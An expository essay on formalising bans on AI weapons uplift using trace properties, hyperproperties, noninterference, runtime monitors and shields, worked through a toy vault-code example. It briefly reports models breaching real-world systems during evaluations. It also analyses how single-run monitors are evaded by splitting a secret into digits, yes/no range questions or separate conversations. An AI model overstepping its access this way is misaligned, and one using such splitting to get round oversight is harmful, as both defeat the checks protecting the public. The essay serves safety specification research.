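# Hyperproperties and information-flow formulations of weapons uplift

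## Weapons uplift, executions and the properties they can have

Weapons uplift is the amount by which access to an AI system increases an actor's chance of making or using a weapon. The actor may be one person or a group, and AI developers worry mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A ban on uplift is harder to specify than a ban on particular words or actions, because help can come in pieces that are unobjectionable individually, and a piece that is decisive for one actor is worthless to another who already has it.

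Computer security researchers face a similar problem. They want to guarantee that a system does not pass a secret to someone who must not learn it, even when no single message contains the secret. Two areas of research bear on this problem. Information flow is the study of what an observer can learn about a secret by watching a system. Hyperproperties are requirements on the whole set of runs a system can produce, rather than on each run by itself. Both offer ways to state exactly what a ban on uplift would prohibit.

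### What developers mean by uplift

The most explicit definition of uplift comes from researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out high-consequence misuse that is "attributable to model assistance relative to public tools alone". If p₁ is the actor's chance of success with the model, and p₀ is the baseline chance without it but with every other source available, then uplift is p₁ − p₀ and can't be determined from either number alone.

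Because uplift is the difference between p₁ and p₀, it depends on who uses the model as well as on what the model answers. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with real expertise from their study, since they can already plan an attack unaided, which makes p₀ high and leaves the model little to add. In most domains they also excluded people with no technical schooling, who could not act on good instructions, so p₁ stays near zero. A model might give the same excellent answers to an expert, a novice and someone with no technical schooling, and only the novice would be much better off. The quality of the answers is therefore a poor proxy for uplift. The study found expert-level instruction in all four weapon domains but material uplift in only one.

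Developers make this comparison, in different words, in their safety frameworks, the policies that set capability thresholds and the protections that go with them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means that the help is measured against what would have happened otherwise, which OpenAI defines as having unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI applies the same test when it decides which risks to track closely. One of its five criteria is that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in that way, at that scale or at that cost with existing tools and without frontier AI.

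Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for weapons uplift. The first covers weapons that already exist in some form, and is met if a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy them. Its wording gives no baseline, though "help" makes no sense without one. The second covers novel weapons, and is met if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what "would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

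So the two companies make the same form of comparison but use different baseline years. Other organisations use other baselines. Gupta and colleagues, who compared six organisations' wordings, report that Meta measures against textbooks, the internet and existing AI. A new model that only matches last year's would add nothing by Meta's measure but might add a great deal by OpenAI's.

The adjectives "meaningful" and "significant" also leave unclear how much help counts. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because their thresholds rest on subjective words without measurable conditions. California's SB-53 now allows fines of up to $1 million when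 a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear.

In its Transparency Hub summary of its system cards, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons but concludes that it does not cross the threshold for novel ones. Expert testers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area failed to notice. The non-novel classification is a precaution rather than a measurement. Anthropic writes of Claude Mythos 5.1, a closely related model, that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model gives significant uplift towards non-novel weapons.

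The passages quoted above date from April 2025, and OpenAI may soon change their wording. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### From advice to action

When a model only answers questions, it contributes only text. A person reads the text and carries out any further steps, and anyone judging the model's contribution can read the same text. Many systems are now agents, which Anthropic describes as models that take actions, such as running code or using websites and apps, instead of only answering. An agent can order goods if it has a browser and a payment card, and it can book laboratory work if it has an account with an outside laboratory. If it is connected to an instrument, it can run the instrument, look at the result and adjust the next step.

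OpenAI's higher, "Critical" threshold covers this. A model can reach it either by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or, when connected to tools and equipment, by completing the full cycle of producing a biological threat without human help. In the second case the model advises no one, and there may be no text that a reader would recognise as instructions, only a series of orders, bookings and commands, perhaps followed by a short message that the job is done.

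AI models can also take harmful actions without a malicious customer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, had found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations. These breaches had nothing to do with weapons, but they show the relevant form of harm, because the harm lay in what the models did over the course of a run.

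Anthropic tested its models for misuse as agents by giving them control of a computer in a closed-off environment and asking for 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission and spreading harmful content. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 79.5% of them and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%, both without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. The refusal rate is a sensible measure here because every task was harmful as stated. It is less informative when an actor splits a task into purchases and bookings of the kind that thousands of honest customers make every day.

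Prohibiting uplift by agents therefore requires judging a sequence of events, including their order and effects. Sentences are only some of those events. Computer science has a standard way to write down such sequences.

### Executions and trace properties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of all executions it can produce. An execution, also called a trace or trajectory, is one complete run of the system, written as a sequence of states. A state is a snapshot of whatever matters for the purpose at hand, such as the contents of a file, the last message sent, or the balance of an account. If t is an execution, t[0] is its first state and t[i] is the state after i steps. For convenience, the model treats all executions as infinite, so when a real run stops, its last state repeats forever.

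A trace property is a requirement that each execution meets or fails on its own. Formally, it is a set P of permitted executions, and a system with the set of executions T satisfies it when every execution in T is permitted (T ⊆ P). An inspector needs only the record of a run to tell whether that run violates the property.

Clarkson and Schneider's first example is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file:

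NRW = { t : there are no i < j such that t[i] is a file read and t[j] is a network write }

Suppose a program reads a payroll file at step 3 and sends a packet at step 8. Then i = 3 and j = 8 show the violation, and the inspector can stop reading at step 8 because nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. This makes NRW a safety property, a trace property whose violation shows in a finite part of one execution and cannot be undone later. More exactly, every execution t outside the property has a finite opening stretch such that every execution with the same opening is also outside it. Leslie Lamport, who brought the term into computing, described such properties informally as ruling out "bad things". The word "safety" has a narrower meaning here than in "AI safety", and a violation need not cause harm. For example, "The assistant never uses the letter q" is a safety property, although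 using the letter is harmless.

Access control, another of their examples, is closer to what agents do. Each operation must be allowed by the rights its requester holds in the preceding state. For example, a rule might let an agent spend money only while the account holder's permission stands, and a single unauthorised purchase would violate it.

Liveness properties, by contrast, require that some "good thing" eventually happens. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of guaranteed service, under which every request eventually gets a response. No finite record can prove that a system has broken this rule, because the response might still come later. Formally, every finite stretch of execution has some continuation that satisfies the property. Adding a deadline, as in "every request gets a response within ten steps", turns the rule into a safety property, because a record of ten steps without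 a response to a request proves a violation.

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Each kind has its own method of proof. To prove a safety property, one finds an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves and that rules out the bad thing. To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity that shrinks as the system runs and cannot shrink for ever, so the good thing must eventually happen. A prohibition written as a trace property could be split into these two parts and proved with these methods, which is a strong practical reason to write it that way.

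### The vault

A toy example can illustrate the comparison without dangerous detail. A vault has a two-digit code, with all 100 codes from 00 to 99 equally likely. An assistant knows the code. An actor with no right to the contents wants them and can try only one code. Without help or another source of information, the actor has a 1 in 100 chance of opening the vault.

The assistant could help in at least four ways. It could tell the actor the code. It could tell the actor only the first digit, which leaves ten possible codes and a 1 in 10 chance. If it controls the door, it could open the vault without saying anything. Or it could repeat a line from a library book. Suppose the book is on an open shelf and contains the first digit of the code, so an actor who looks there has a 1 in 10 chance before the assistant says anything.

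| What the assistant does | Chance without it | Chance with it | Uplift | Codes the actor must still consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the code | 1/100 | 1 | 99/100 | 1 |
| Tells the first digit | 1/100 | 1/10 | 9/100 | 10 |
| Opens the vault | 1/100 | 1 | 99/100 | 100 |
| Repeats the library book | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 | 10 |

In one possible execution, the code is initially 47, the door is shut and nobody has spoken. The actor asks for help, the assistant answers "the first digit is 4", the actor dials 42, and the door stays shut from then on. Some trace properties are easy to write for this example. "The assistant never states the full code" and "the assistant never opens the door for anyone but the owner" are safety properties, and an assistant that did nothing would satisfy both. "An owner who asks is eventually let in" is a liveness property, which requires something to happen.

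The rule against stating the code covers the most direct form of help but not the other three. The rule about the door covers the case where the door is opened for the actor. In that case, the actor takes the contents without learning anything about the code. If the door closed again, the actor's chance of opening it with the dial would again be 1 in 100. A limit on what the actor learns about the code would therefore not rule out this form of help, although the uplift is as large as it can be.

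Telling the first digit and repeating the book are harder to separate, because the message and everything else that passes between the actor and the assistant can be the same in both cases while the library differs. If the library's contents were written into the state, a rule about single executions could refer to them, but somebody would first have to work out the baseline, meaning what the actor could have done without the assistant. Developers define uplift as a difference between two situations, and an ordinary record of a run describes only one of them. Noninterference, the classic requirement that what an observer sees must not depend on the secret, is also about more than one run, so it is a natural place to look for help.

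A satisfactory prohibition should forbid telling the code and opening the vault but allow the library book. Whether it should forbid the single digit depends on how much help is too much, which words like "significant" don't specify. Which formal requirement forbids the right cases?

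## The case for rules that judge one trajectory at a time

The simplest way to write the prohibition is to list acts the system must never perform, such as stating the code or opening the door to a stranger. Each rule on the list is a trace property.

The main argument for such a list is that everyone, including developers and customers, can know in advance what it forbids. A ban on "significant" uplift gives them little guidance. The list also ties each violation to one step of one run, so an investigator can find out which system took that step and at whose request. Under a rule that compared runs, an answer to one customer might be a violation only because of what the system told another, and it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for either answer. Finally, a program can enforce many of the listed rules at runtime by stopping the system just before a forbidden step.

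### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that monitors that watch the steps of one running program and can only halt it can enforce safety properties and nothing more. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems work this way.

The proof follows from the monitor's limits. The monitor has no information about other runs the program might have produced, so it must judge each run by itself, and the policy must therefore be a trace property. It also can't observe later steps, so it can't let an unacceptable partial run continue on the chance that a later step will fix it, because the program might stop before then. Every continuation of an unacceptable partial run must therefore count as unacceptable too. The monitor must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it would never reject it. Together, these conditions mean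 that every forbidden run begins with a finite partial run that no continuation can make acceptable, which is the definition of a safety property.

One of Schneider's examples is an online sale. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop. Similarly, a monitor can keep strangers out of the vault but can't guarantee that the owner eventually gets in.

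Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is set in program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it. Monitors for AI agents have a similar problem, since they can block an order but can't recall a parcel that the supplier has already sent.

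Schneider builds a monitor from a security automaton, a small machine that reads the program's steps one by one. The automaton for "no sending after reading a file" has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it accepts any step, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. In that state it has no move for a send, so the monitor halts the program if it tries to send. Several automata can run side by side, and a run fails if any of them rejects it. Engineers still build monitors this way. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes a monitor inside an operating system kernel that runs one automaton per rule and reports a violation when any of them does.

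This makes it easy to add rules. Removing possible runs from a system never breaks a safety property, so adding a new refusal can't violate an old prohibition. For the same reason, a monitor can enforce a policy that is too hard to state exactly by enforcing a stricter one. Preventing information flow is not a trace property, and Schneider notes that monitors said to do it actually enforce a stricter rule that implies it. However, the stricter rule also stops harmless runs. For example, forbidding an assistant to mention any digit stops it from revealing the code, but also from repeating the library book.

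Schneider also warns that an automaton depends on a complete list of steps. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works only if its author has found them all.

### Limits on cost, and shields

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards, has its own ways of stating prohibitions. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Altman's work of 1999. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The constrained version gives each step a cost as well as a reward. In the version set out in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the total cost C(t) of a run t is the sum of the costs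 of its steps. The agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a limit d:

E[C(t)] ≤ d

Training algorithms usually turn the limit into a penalty. They subtract λ(E[C(t)] − d) from the expected reward and adjust the penalty weight λ until the agent stays within the limit.

Suppose a run of the vault has a cost of 1 if the assistant states the code and 0 otherwise, and the limit d on expected cost is 0.01. An assistant that states the code in one run out of a hundred complies. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about chemical plants, where such a limit controls the expected cost over many episodes but doesn't prohibit individual violations. The limit amounts to a rule for each run only when d is 0, because costs can't be negative and any run with a positive cost must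 then have probability zero.

An expected-cost limit above zero therefore applies to the whole distribution of runs. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the distinction with response times. Requiring the mean response time in each run to be under a second is a trace property, but requiring the mean over all runs to be under a second is not, because a slow run is then acceptable only if enough of the others are fast.

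But the limit still caps an average of scores given to each run separately, which leaves a gap. An assistant could add a fixed number k to the first digit of the code and say the last digit of the sum. An actor who knows k learns the first digit. There are ten such assistants, one for each k from 0 to 9. Across the ten, each first digit is paired with each spoken digit equally often, as it is for an assistant that says a random digit and so reveals nothing. So however we score the combinations of code and spoken digit, the average of the ten assistants' expected scores equals the random assistant's expected score. At least one of the ten must therefore have an expected score no higher than the random assistant's, so any limit that allows random digits also allows an assistant that reveals the first digit.

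Other ways of stating goals also have gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares seventeen of them and finds meaningful limits on what each can express, except for direct rankings of policies, which can express any objective by definition.

Shielding comes closer to a list of forbidden acts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write the rule in temporal logic, a language with operators such as G for "always". For example, "G(the door opens → the owner asked)" means that at every step, if the door opens, the owner asked for it. A program called a shield then blocks actions that would break the rule, either by giving the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or by replacing an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

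Unlike Schneider's monitor, the shield accounts for future violations. Its designers combine an automaton for the rule with a simplified model of the environment and treat the result as a game between the agent and the environment. They compute the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that leaves this set. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, while nothing has yet gone wrong. The guarantee holds however the agent learns or reasons, which is attractive when nobody fully understands the agent. However, the model must cover everything relevant that the real environment might do.

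Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that when a rule tolerates some risk, no shield can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with any compliant agent. Their counterexample also applies to the vault. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to come by day or by night, and the door may open to the stranger with probability at most 0.5. An assistant that opens only by day complies, as does one that opens only by night, but one that opens at both times breaks the rule. During a daytime visit, a shield has no information about what the assistant would have done at night. If the shield allows the door to open in both cases, it doesn't stop the assistant that opens at both times, and if it blocks either case, it interferes with an assistant that was within the limit. Rules that tolerate no risk avoid this problem, so the case for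 judging one trajectory at a time is strongest for absolute prohibitions.

### One digit at a time

"The assistant never states the full code" is an absolute prohibition, and a monitor can enforce it by halting the assistant before it says "47". The actor can then ask for the first digit in one message and the second in the next. Neither answer contains the full code, but together they let the actor open the vault.

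A slightly larger automaton fixes this by remembering which digits the assistant has given and halting it before it gives the other one. The policy it enforces is still a safety property. But the actor can also ask whether the code is below 50, then whether it is below 25, and so on. If the code is 47, six well-chosen questions leave only 46 and 47, and a single try then succeeds half the time. We could ban comparisons too, but the actor could ask whether the code is a multiple of three, or whether its digits add up to more than ten. Schneider's warning about obscure ways to send a message also applies to hints. Spreading the questions over several conversations would also defeat the monitor, unless somebody joined the records.

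### Putting the actor's knowledge into the state

Defenders of single-trajectory rules can reasonably reply that all these hints matter because they change what the actor believes about the code, so the rule can refer to that belief directly. If each state includes the probability that the actor assigns to the true code, the rule can forbid every run in which this probability exceeds 0.5.

A run that reveals both digits breaks this rule at the second digit. The six questions about ranges bring the probability to exactly 0.5, and the rule forbids a further answer that would identify the code. The rule no longer depends on how the hint is worded. Opening the vault doesn't change any belief about the code, so a separate rule covers it. Together, the two rules forbid revealing the code and opening the vault but allow the library book, as a satisfactory prohibition should. They also allow revealing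 a single digit, which a lower threshold would forbid.

Enlarging the state is legitimate. In one construction, Clarkson and Schneider include the next step's probabilities in it. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state. Each safety cost reduces that budget, and the limit then holds on every run with probability one instead of on average.

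Working monitors for beliefs also exist. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies* (Mardziel, Magill and Hicks, 2011) describes a monitor that estimates what a person querying a database believes about secret data, and denies any query that could raise this knowledge above a threshold. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) describes one that enforces rules such as "this researcher's belief that a patient has cancer must stay below 50%". In its example, every patient has a 5% chance of developing lung cancer, smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15. A researcher may not see Carl's diagnosis but may see that he smokes and that both his parents have cancer, which puts his chance at 60%. A list of forbidden records would allow all of these queries, but a monitor that tracks the researcher's belief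 can refuse the one that would take it over the limit.

### Where the belief comes from

The budget in *Saute RL* and the belief in the vault differ in one important way. To find the remaining budget, we add up the costs in the run so far. To find the actor's belief, we also need to know what the assistant would have said if the code had been different. After any number of steps, the actor's belief in the true code is

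Pr(runs that look the same to the actor so far and have the same code) / Pr(runs that look the same to the actor so far)

Both probabilities concern sets of runs. *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (2015) describes a version without probabilities, in which an attacker's knowledge is the set of states that might be the real one. A smaller set means more precise knowledge.

Suppose the code is 47, the actor asks for it, and the assistant answers "47". If the assistant always tells the truth, the actor could see this exchange only in runs where the code is 47, so the actor's belief that it is 47 rises to 1. But an assistant that says "47" whatever the code is would produce the same exchange. An actor who knew this would learn nothing, and the belief would stay at 0.01. The events in the two runs are identical, but only the first run breaks the rule. Schneider likewise pointed out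 that, in general, whether information flows in a given run depends partly on what happens in other possible runs.

Refusals make the dependence easier to see. Suppose the earlier answers have left 46, 47 and 48, and the actor asks whether the code is 46. If it is, answering "yes" would raise the actor's belief to 1, so the monitor must refuse. If the code is 47, answering "no" would leave two codes and a belief of 0.5, which the rule allows. But if the monitor refused only when the code was 46, the refusal would reveal the code. The monitor must therefore also refuse when the code is 47, because of what it would have had to do if the code were 46. Both groups of database researchers have to guard against this leak, and it is why Mardziel and colleagues deny any query that *could* cross the threshold.

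The reply turns the prohibition into a property of one trajectory, but only by putting the comparison between trajectories into the definition of the state. Someone still has to check the whole set of trajectories to confirm that the number written in the state is right. Similarly, when Clarkson and Schneider write probabilities into states, they separately require that the system's trajectories together encode a valid probability function.

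The method can still work if we know how the system behaves and what the actor believed at the start, because a monitor can then compute the actor's belief during a single run and halt that run. Guarnieri and colleagues can use such a monitor because it includes a model of the attacker and because their users only read the database. Someone trying to prevent weapons uplift would have to supply an equivalent model for actors whose knowledge nobody has measured.

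The same difficulty arises if the rule mentions harm instead of belief. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that forbidding an AI system from taking any action that may plausibly cause harm to a human requires formal definitions of harm and causation, as well as a mathematical model of the world. Many definitions of causation ask what would have happened without the action, which again means considering a run other than the recorded one.

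A limit on belief also leaves out the baseline. Suppose we lower the threshold to 0.05 to forbid the single digit. An actor who has read the library book already has a belief of 0.1, so the run breaks the rule before the assistant says anything. A rule that held the assistant responsible only for what it adds would also need the state to include the baseline belief.

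## The case for treating uplift as a relation between executions

If a rule against uplift has to compare runs anyway, the comparison can go in the rule instead of in the definition of a state. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) wrote rules of this kind for multi-user systems. They called their requirement noninterference, and information-flow researchers have since produced many variants.

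### Noninterference

One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Goguen and Meseguer make this exact with a simple machine. Users give it commands one at a time, each command may change the machine's state, and what a user sees depends on the state. A history w is a list of who gave which command, in order. Let see(u, w) be what user u sees after the history w, and let w − A be the same history with every command from group A deleted. Group A does not interfere with group B if

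see(u, w) = see(u, w − A) for every history w and every user u in B

Suppose the owner of the vault sets the code to 47 and the actor then asks for it. Deleting the owner's command leaves a history in which the actor asks but nobody has set a code. If the assistant answers "47" in the first history and something else in the second, the owner has interfered with the actor, meaning that information about the code has reached the actor. Keeping the owner's command and changing the number in it is simpler for the vault. The requirement is then that an actor who does the same things sees the same things, whatever the code is.

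The deletion also resembles the comparison in the definition of uplift. Goguen and Meseguer intended their model to cover systems that are partly or entirely manual, so the assistant can be one of the users. If we delete everything the assistant does and the actor still sees the same things, the assistant has contributed nothing. Telling the actor the code, giving the first digit and opening the door all fail this test, but so do repeating the library book and saying good morning. The deletion also keeps the actor's own moves. An actor who dialled 47 after hearing the code still dials 47 in the shortened history, although without the hint the actor would probably have tried something else. Noninterference therefore has the right form, because it compares a run with help to a run without it, but it counts every difference as a violation and doesn't model what the actor would have done alone.

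### Why no set of permitted runs can express it

A single answer can't show whether the assistant is leaking the code, and this yields a proof that noninterference is not a trace property.

If noninterference were a trace property, there would be a set P of permitted runs such that an assistant is noninterfering exactly when all its runs are in P. We write (c, a) for the run in which the code is c, the actor asks for it, and the assistant outputs a.

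1. An assistant that says "42" whatever the code is reveals nothing, so all hundred of its runs are in P. One of them is (42, 42).
2. The same argument works for an assistant that always says "00", one that always says "01", and so on. P therefore contains (00, 00), (01, 01) and every other run in which the assistant happens to name the right code.
3. Those hundred runs are exactly the runs of an assistant that always tells the truth. All of them are in P, so P permits this assistant, although it gives the code to anyone who asks. This contradicts the assumption.

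Whether (42, 42) is acceptable therefore depends on what the assistant says when the code is different. Adding the actor's belief to each state avoids the contradiction only because that belief already depends on this comparison between executions.

Clarkson and Schneider report that every information-flow policy they investigated had this character. They call the result only suggestive, because researchers have no agreed definition of an information-flow policy, but they believe that information flow is "intrinsically tied to correlations between (not within) executions".

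### From permitted runs to permitted systems

Clarkson and Schneider's solution is the hyperproperty, a set of permitted systems in which each system is represented by the set T of all its runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H, whereas it satisfies a trace property P, which is a set of permitted runs, when T ⊆ P.

Any trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, which permits every system whose runs all lie in P. Someone who adopts hyperproperties can therefore keep every single-run rule, including the rule about the door.

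Noninterference itself comes in several versions, and they disagree about randomness. Observational determinism requires a system to look deterministic to the observer, so that two runs that start alike for the observer must also continue alike:

OD = { T : for all t and t′ in T, if t[0] =L t′[0] then t ≈L t′ }

Here =L means that the observer can't tell two states apart, and ≈L means the same for whole runs. (L stands for "low", the traditional label for someone without clearance.) A vault with code 47 and a vault with code 12 look the same from outside, so the conversations that follow must look the same too. This requirement rules out an assistant that leaks the code, but also one that says a random number, even though that reveals nothing about the code. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so few would meet it.

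Generalized noninterference allows for randomness. For any two runs t₁ and t₂, the system must also have a third run t₃ that combines the secret inputs of t₁ with everything the observer saw in t₂:

GNI = { T : for all t₁ and t₂ in T there is a t₃ in T with the secret inputs of t₁ and the observer's events of t₂ }

In other words, whatever the actor saw must have been possible under every code. The assistant that says random numbers passes, but so does one that gives the true code 99 times in 100 and otherwise says a random number, because every number remains possible under every code. An actor who hears "47" from this second assistant should dial 47. The second assistant fails Clarkson and Schneider's probabilistic version, which requires each observation to have the same *probability* whatever the secret is. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives the first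 two requirements as formulas of HyperLTL, a temporal logic that can refer to several runs at once.

Calling a ban on uplift a hyperproperty adds little information. Clarkson and Schneider model systems as sets of runs, so every requirement on a system's behaviour is a hyperproperty by definition. This includes requirements on more than one system, such as the actor's world with the assistant and the same world without it, because a single combined system can run both and record their states in pairs. It matters more which kind of hyperproperty the ban is, because that determines what evidence can prove a violation.

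### How many runs prove a violation

A safety property fails visibly, in a finite part of one run. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea to hyperproperties by imagining an observer who watches a system and can restart it at any time. After a while the observer has a finite collection M of partial runs. A system extends M if each partial run in M is the beginning of one of the system's runs. A hyperproperty H is then hypersafety if, for every system outside H, there is a finite collection M such that

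- the system extends M, and
- every system that extends M is outside H.

If M never needs more than k partial runs, H is k-safety. For k = 1 this is ordinary safety.

Observational determinism is a 2-safety property, so two transcripts can prove a violation. If the assistant says "47" in a transcript where the code is 47, and "12" in another where the code is 12, it has violated the property, whatever it says in other conversations.

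The same two transcripts do not settle whether the assistant satisfies generalized noninterference. The assistant might also be able to say "12" when the code is 47 and "47" when the code is 12, and those two further runs would make it compliant. No finite collection of transcripts can prove a violation, because further runs could always make the system compliant. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind hyperliveness. The probabilistic version is hypersafety if the system has finitely many states, but proving a violation then requires every partial run that contributes to the probability in question, and there may be a huge number of them.

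An investigator who finds a breach of a k-safety rule can name a set of at most k runs that together prove it, though no single run need be wrong by itself. This partly answers the complaint that rules about several runs leave nobody responsible. A k-safety rule also reduces to an ordinary safety rule on k copies of the system running side by side, so existing methods can check it.

### A secret in k pieces

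Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach leaves out what they call the aggregation problem, in which someone works out unauthorised information from pieces they were authorised to have. This problem matters a great deal for weapons uplift, and one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples captures a simple form of it.

Secret sharing splits a secret into k pieces, called shares, that reveal it only when someone has them all. To split the code 47 into three shares, someone picks two numbers from 0 to 99 at random, say 61 and 20, and chooses a third so that the sum ends in 47. The third share is 66, because 61 + 20 + 66 = 147. Anyone who has only two shares still finds all 100 codes equally likely.

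Suppose the assistant stores the three shares and can give them out. Under Clarkson and Schneider's requirement, SecSₖ, a system must not output all k shares across its executions taken together. An assistant that gives 61 to one person, 20 to another and 66 to a third breaks SecS₃, although no single conversation reveals anything about the code. A set of permitted executions can't express this requirement, because each of the three conversations could also have come from an assistant that meets it.

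For a fixed k, the rule is k-safety. If an assistant gives out all k shares, an auditor can prove it with one partial run per share, or fewer if a run contains several shares. Fewer than k runs are not always enough, because Monday's and Tuesday's conversations alone are consistent with an assistant that never reveals the third share.

When the number of shares isn't known in advance, we can use the rule SecS, which requires a system to satisfy SecSₖ for every k. SecS is still hypersafety, because a system that breaks it breaks SecSₖ for some k, and k partial runs are then enough to prove the violation. But it is not k-safety for any fixed k. For any n, we can split the code into n + 1 shares and have the assistant give out one per run. Any n of its runs leave out at least one share, so they could have come from an assistant that obeys the rule.

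Within this theory, SecS is the closest match to a dangerous procedure released in harmless parts. Each answer is one that a permitted assistant could give, and the harm arises only when somebody combines them. Proof that an assistant has given the procedure away must therefore include all the answers that complete it. Five conversations are enough for a procedure with five essential parts, but no fixed number is enough if actors can keep dividing their questions into smaller ones.

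The match is imperfect. Shares are useless until the last one arrives, but most of a procedure may help someone who already knows the rest, and some parts may be in a library. SecSₖ also doesn't account for who receives what, so giving three shares to three strangers who never meet violates it just as giving all three to one person does. This is strict, but a developer that can't tell whether three accounts belong to the same person might want it.

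A monitor can enforce SecSₖ with a single-trajectory rule by choosing one share of the procedure and blocking it every time. This has little effect on honest users if one of the shares has no other use. If every share has honest uses, though, the monitor has to block one of them for everybody to prevent a combination that few people would ever assemble.

### When removing behaviour breaks the rule

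Removing possible runs from a system never breaks a single-run safety rule, but it can break a rule about how runs relate to each other. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so the system satisfies the policy that its possible outputs must not depend on secrets. Without the first two options, the system always outputs h. Every remaining run was possible before, but the output now reveals the secret.

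Programmers run into this because they often develop software by stepwise refinement, starting with a specification that leaves choices open and settling them one by one, so that each step only removes behaviours. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* calls it well known that security properties tend not to survive such steps. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* has developed one remedy, pop-refinement, in which a specification is a condition on whole programs and each step narrows the set of programs allowed. If every program in the original set meets a requirement, including a hyperproperty, the final program meets it too.

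A hyperproperty H is subset-closed if, whenever it permits a system T, it also permits every system T′ ⊆ T, so removing runs from a permitted system never violates H. Observational determinism is subset-closed because it only compares runs that the system has, and removing a run leaves fewer pairs to compare. Generalized noninterference is not, because it requires certain runs to exist, and the removed run may be one of them. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hypersafety property is subset-closed.

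| Requirement | Most partial runs needed to prove a violation | Survives removal of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant never states the full code | 1 | Yes |
| Observational determinism | 2 | Yes |
| SecSₖ, for a fixed k | k | Yes |
| SecS, for every k together | Finite, but with no upper limit | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | No finite number is enough | No |

Clarkson and Schneider write about programs, not trained models, so applying their work to machine learning is an inference made here and not one of their results. Developers often narrow a model's behaviour with further training. An assistant that may answer a question about the code with any number, true or false, satisfies generalized noninterference. Suppose the developer then trains it to stop saying false things, which is usually an improvement. Every answer it still gives was possible before, but it now tells the actor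 the code.

If the inference is right, a developer who relies on a rule like generalized noninterference can't assume that a compliant model remains compliant after learning to refuse or avoid some answers. This is a good reason to prefer subset-closed rules, because removing answers from a compliant model can't make it violate them. But real training also changes how likely each answer is and may introduce new ones, so the developer should test the model again under either kind of rule.

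### The objection from ordinary science

Strict noninterference would make a scientific assistant useless. The vault's code is a single number unrelated to anything else a person might want to know, whereas the knowledge behind a weapon is largely ordinary chemistry and biology. A student who asks why heat speeds up a reaction needs some of the same facts. If those facts count as the secret, the rule forbids every correct answer because it depends on them, and an assistant could comply only by giving answers that would be the same if chemistry were different.

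Security researchers faced this problem with much simpler systems. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) surveys the ways programs can deliberately release some secret information. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that noninterference rejects a program that publishes the average of a list of secret salaries. Noninterference also rejects any program that checks passwords, because even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong. By this standard the vault's lock leaks information, since an actor who tries 42 and fails has only 99 codes left to consider.

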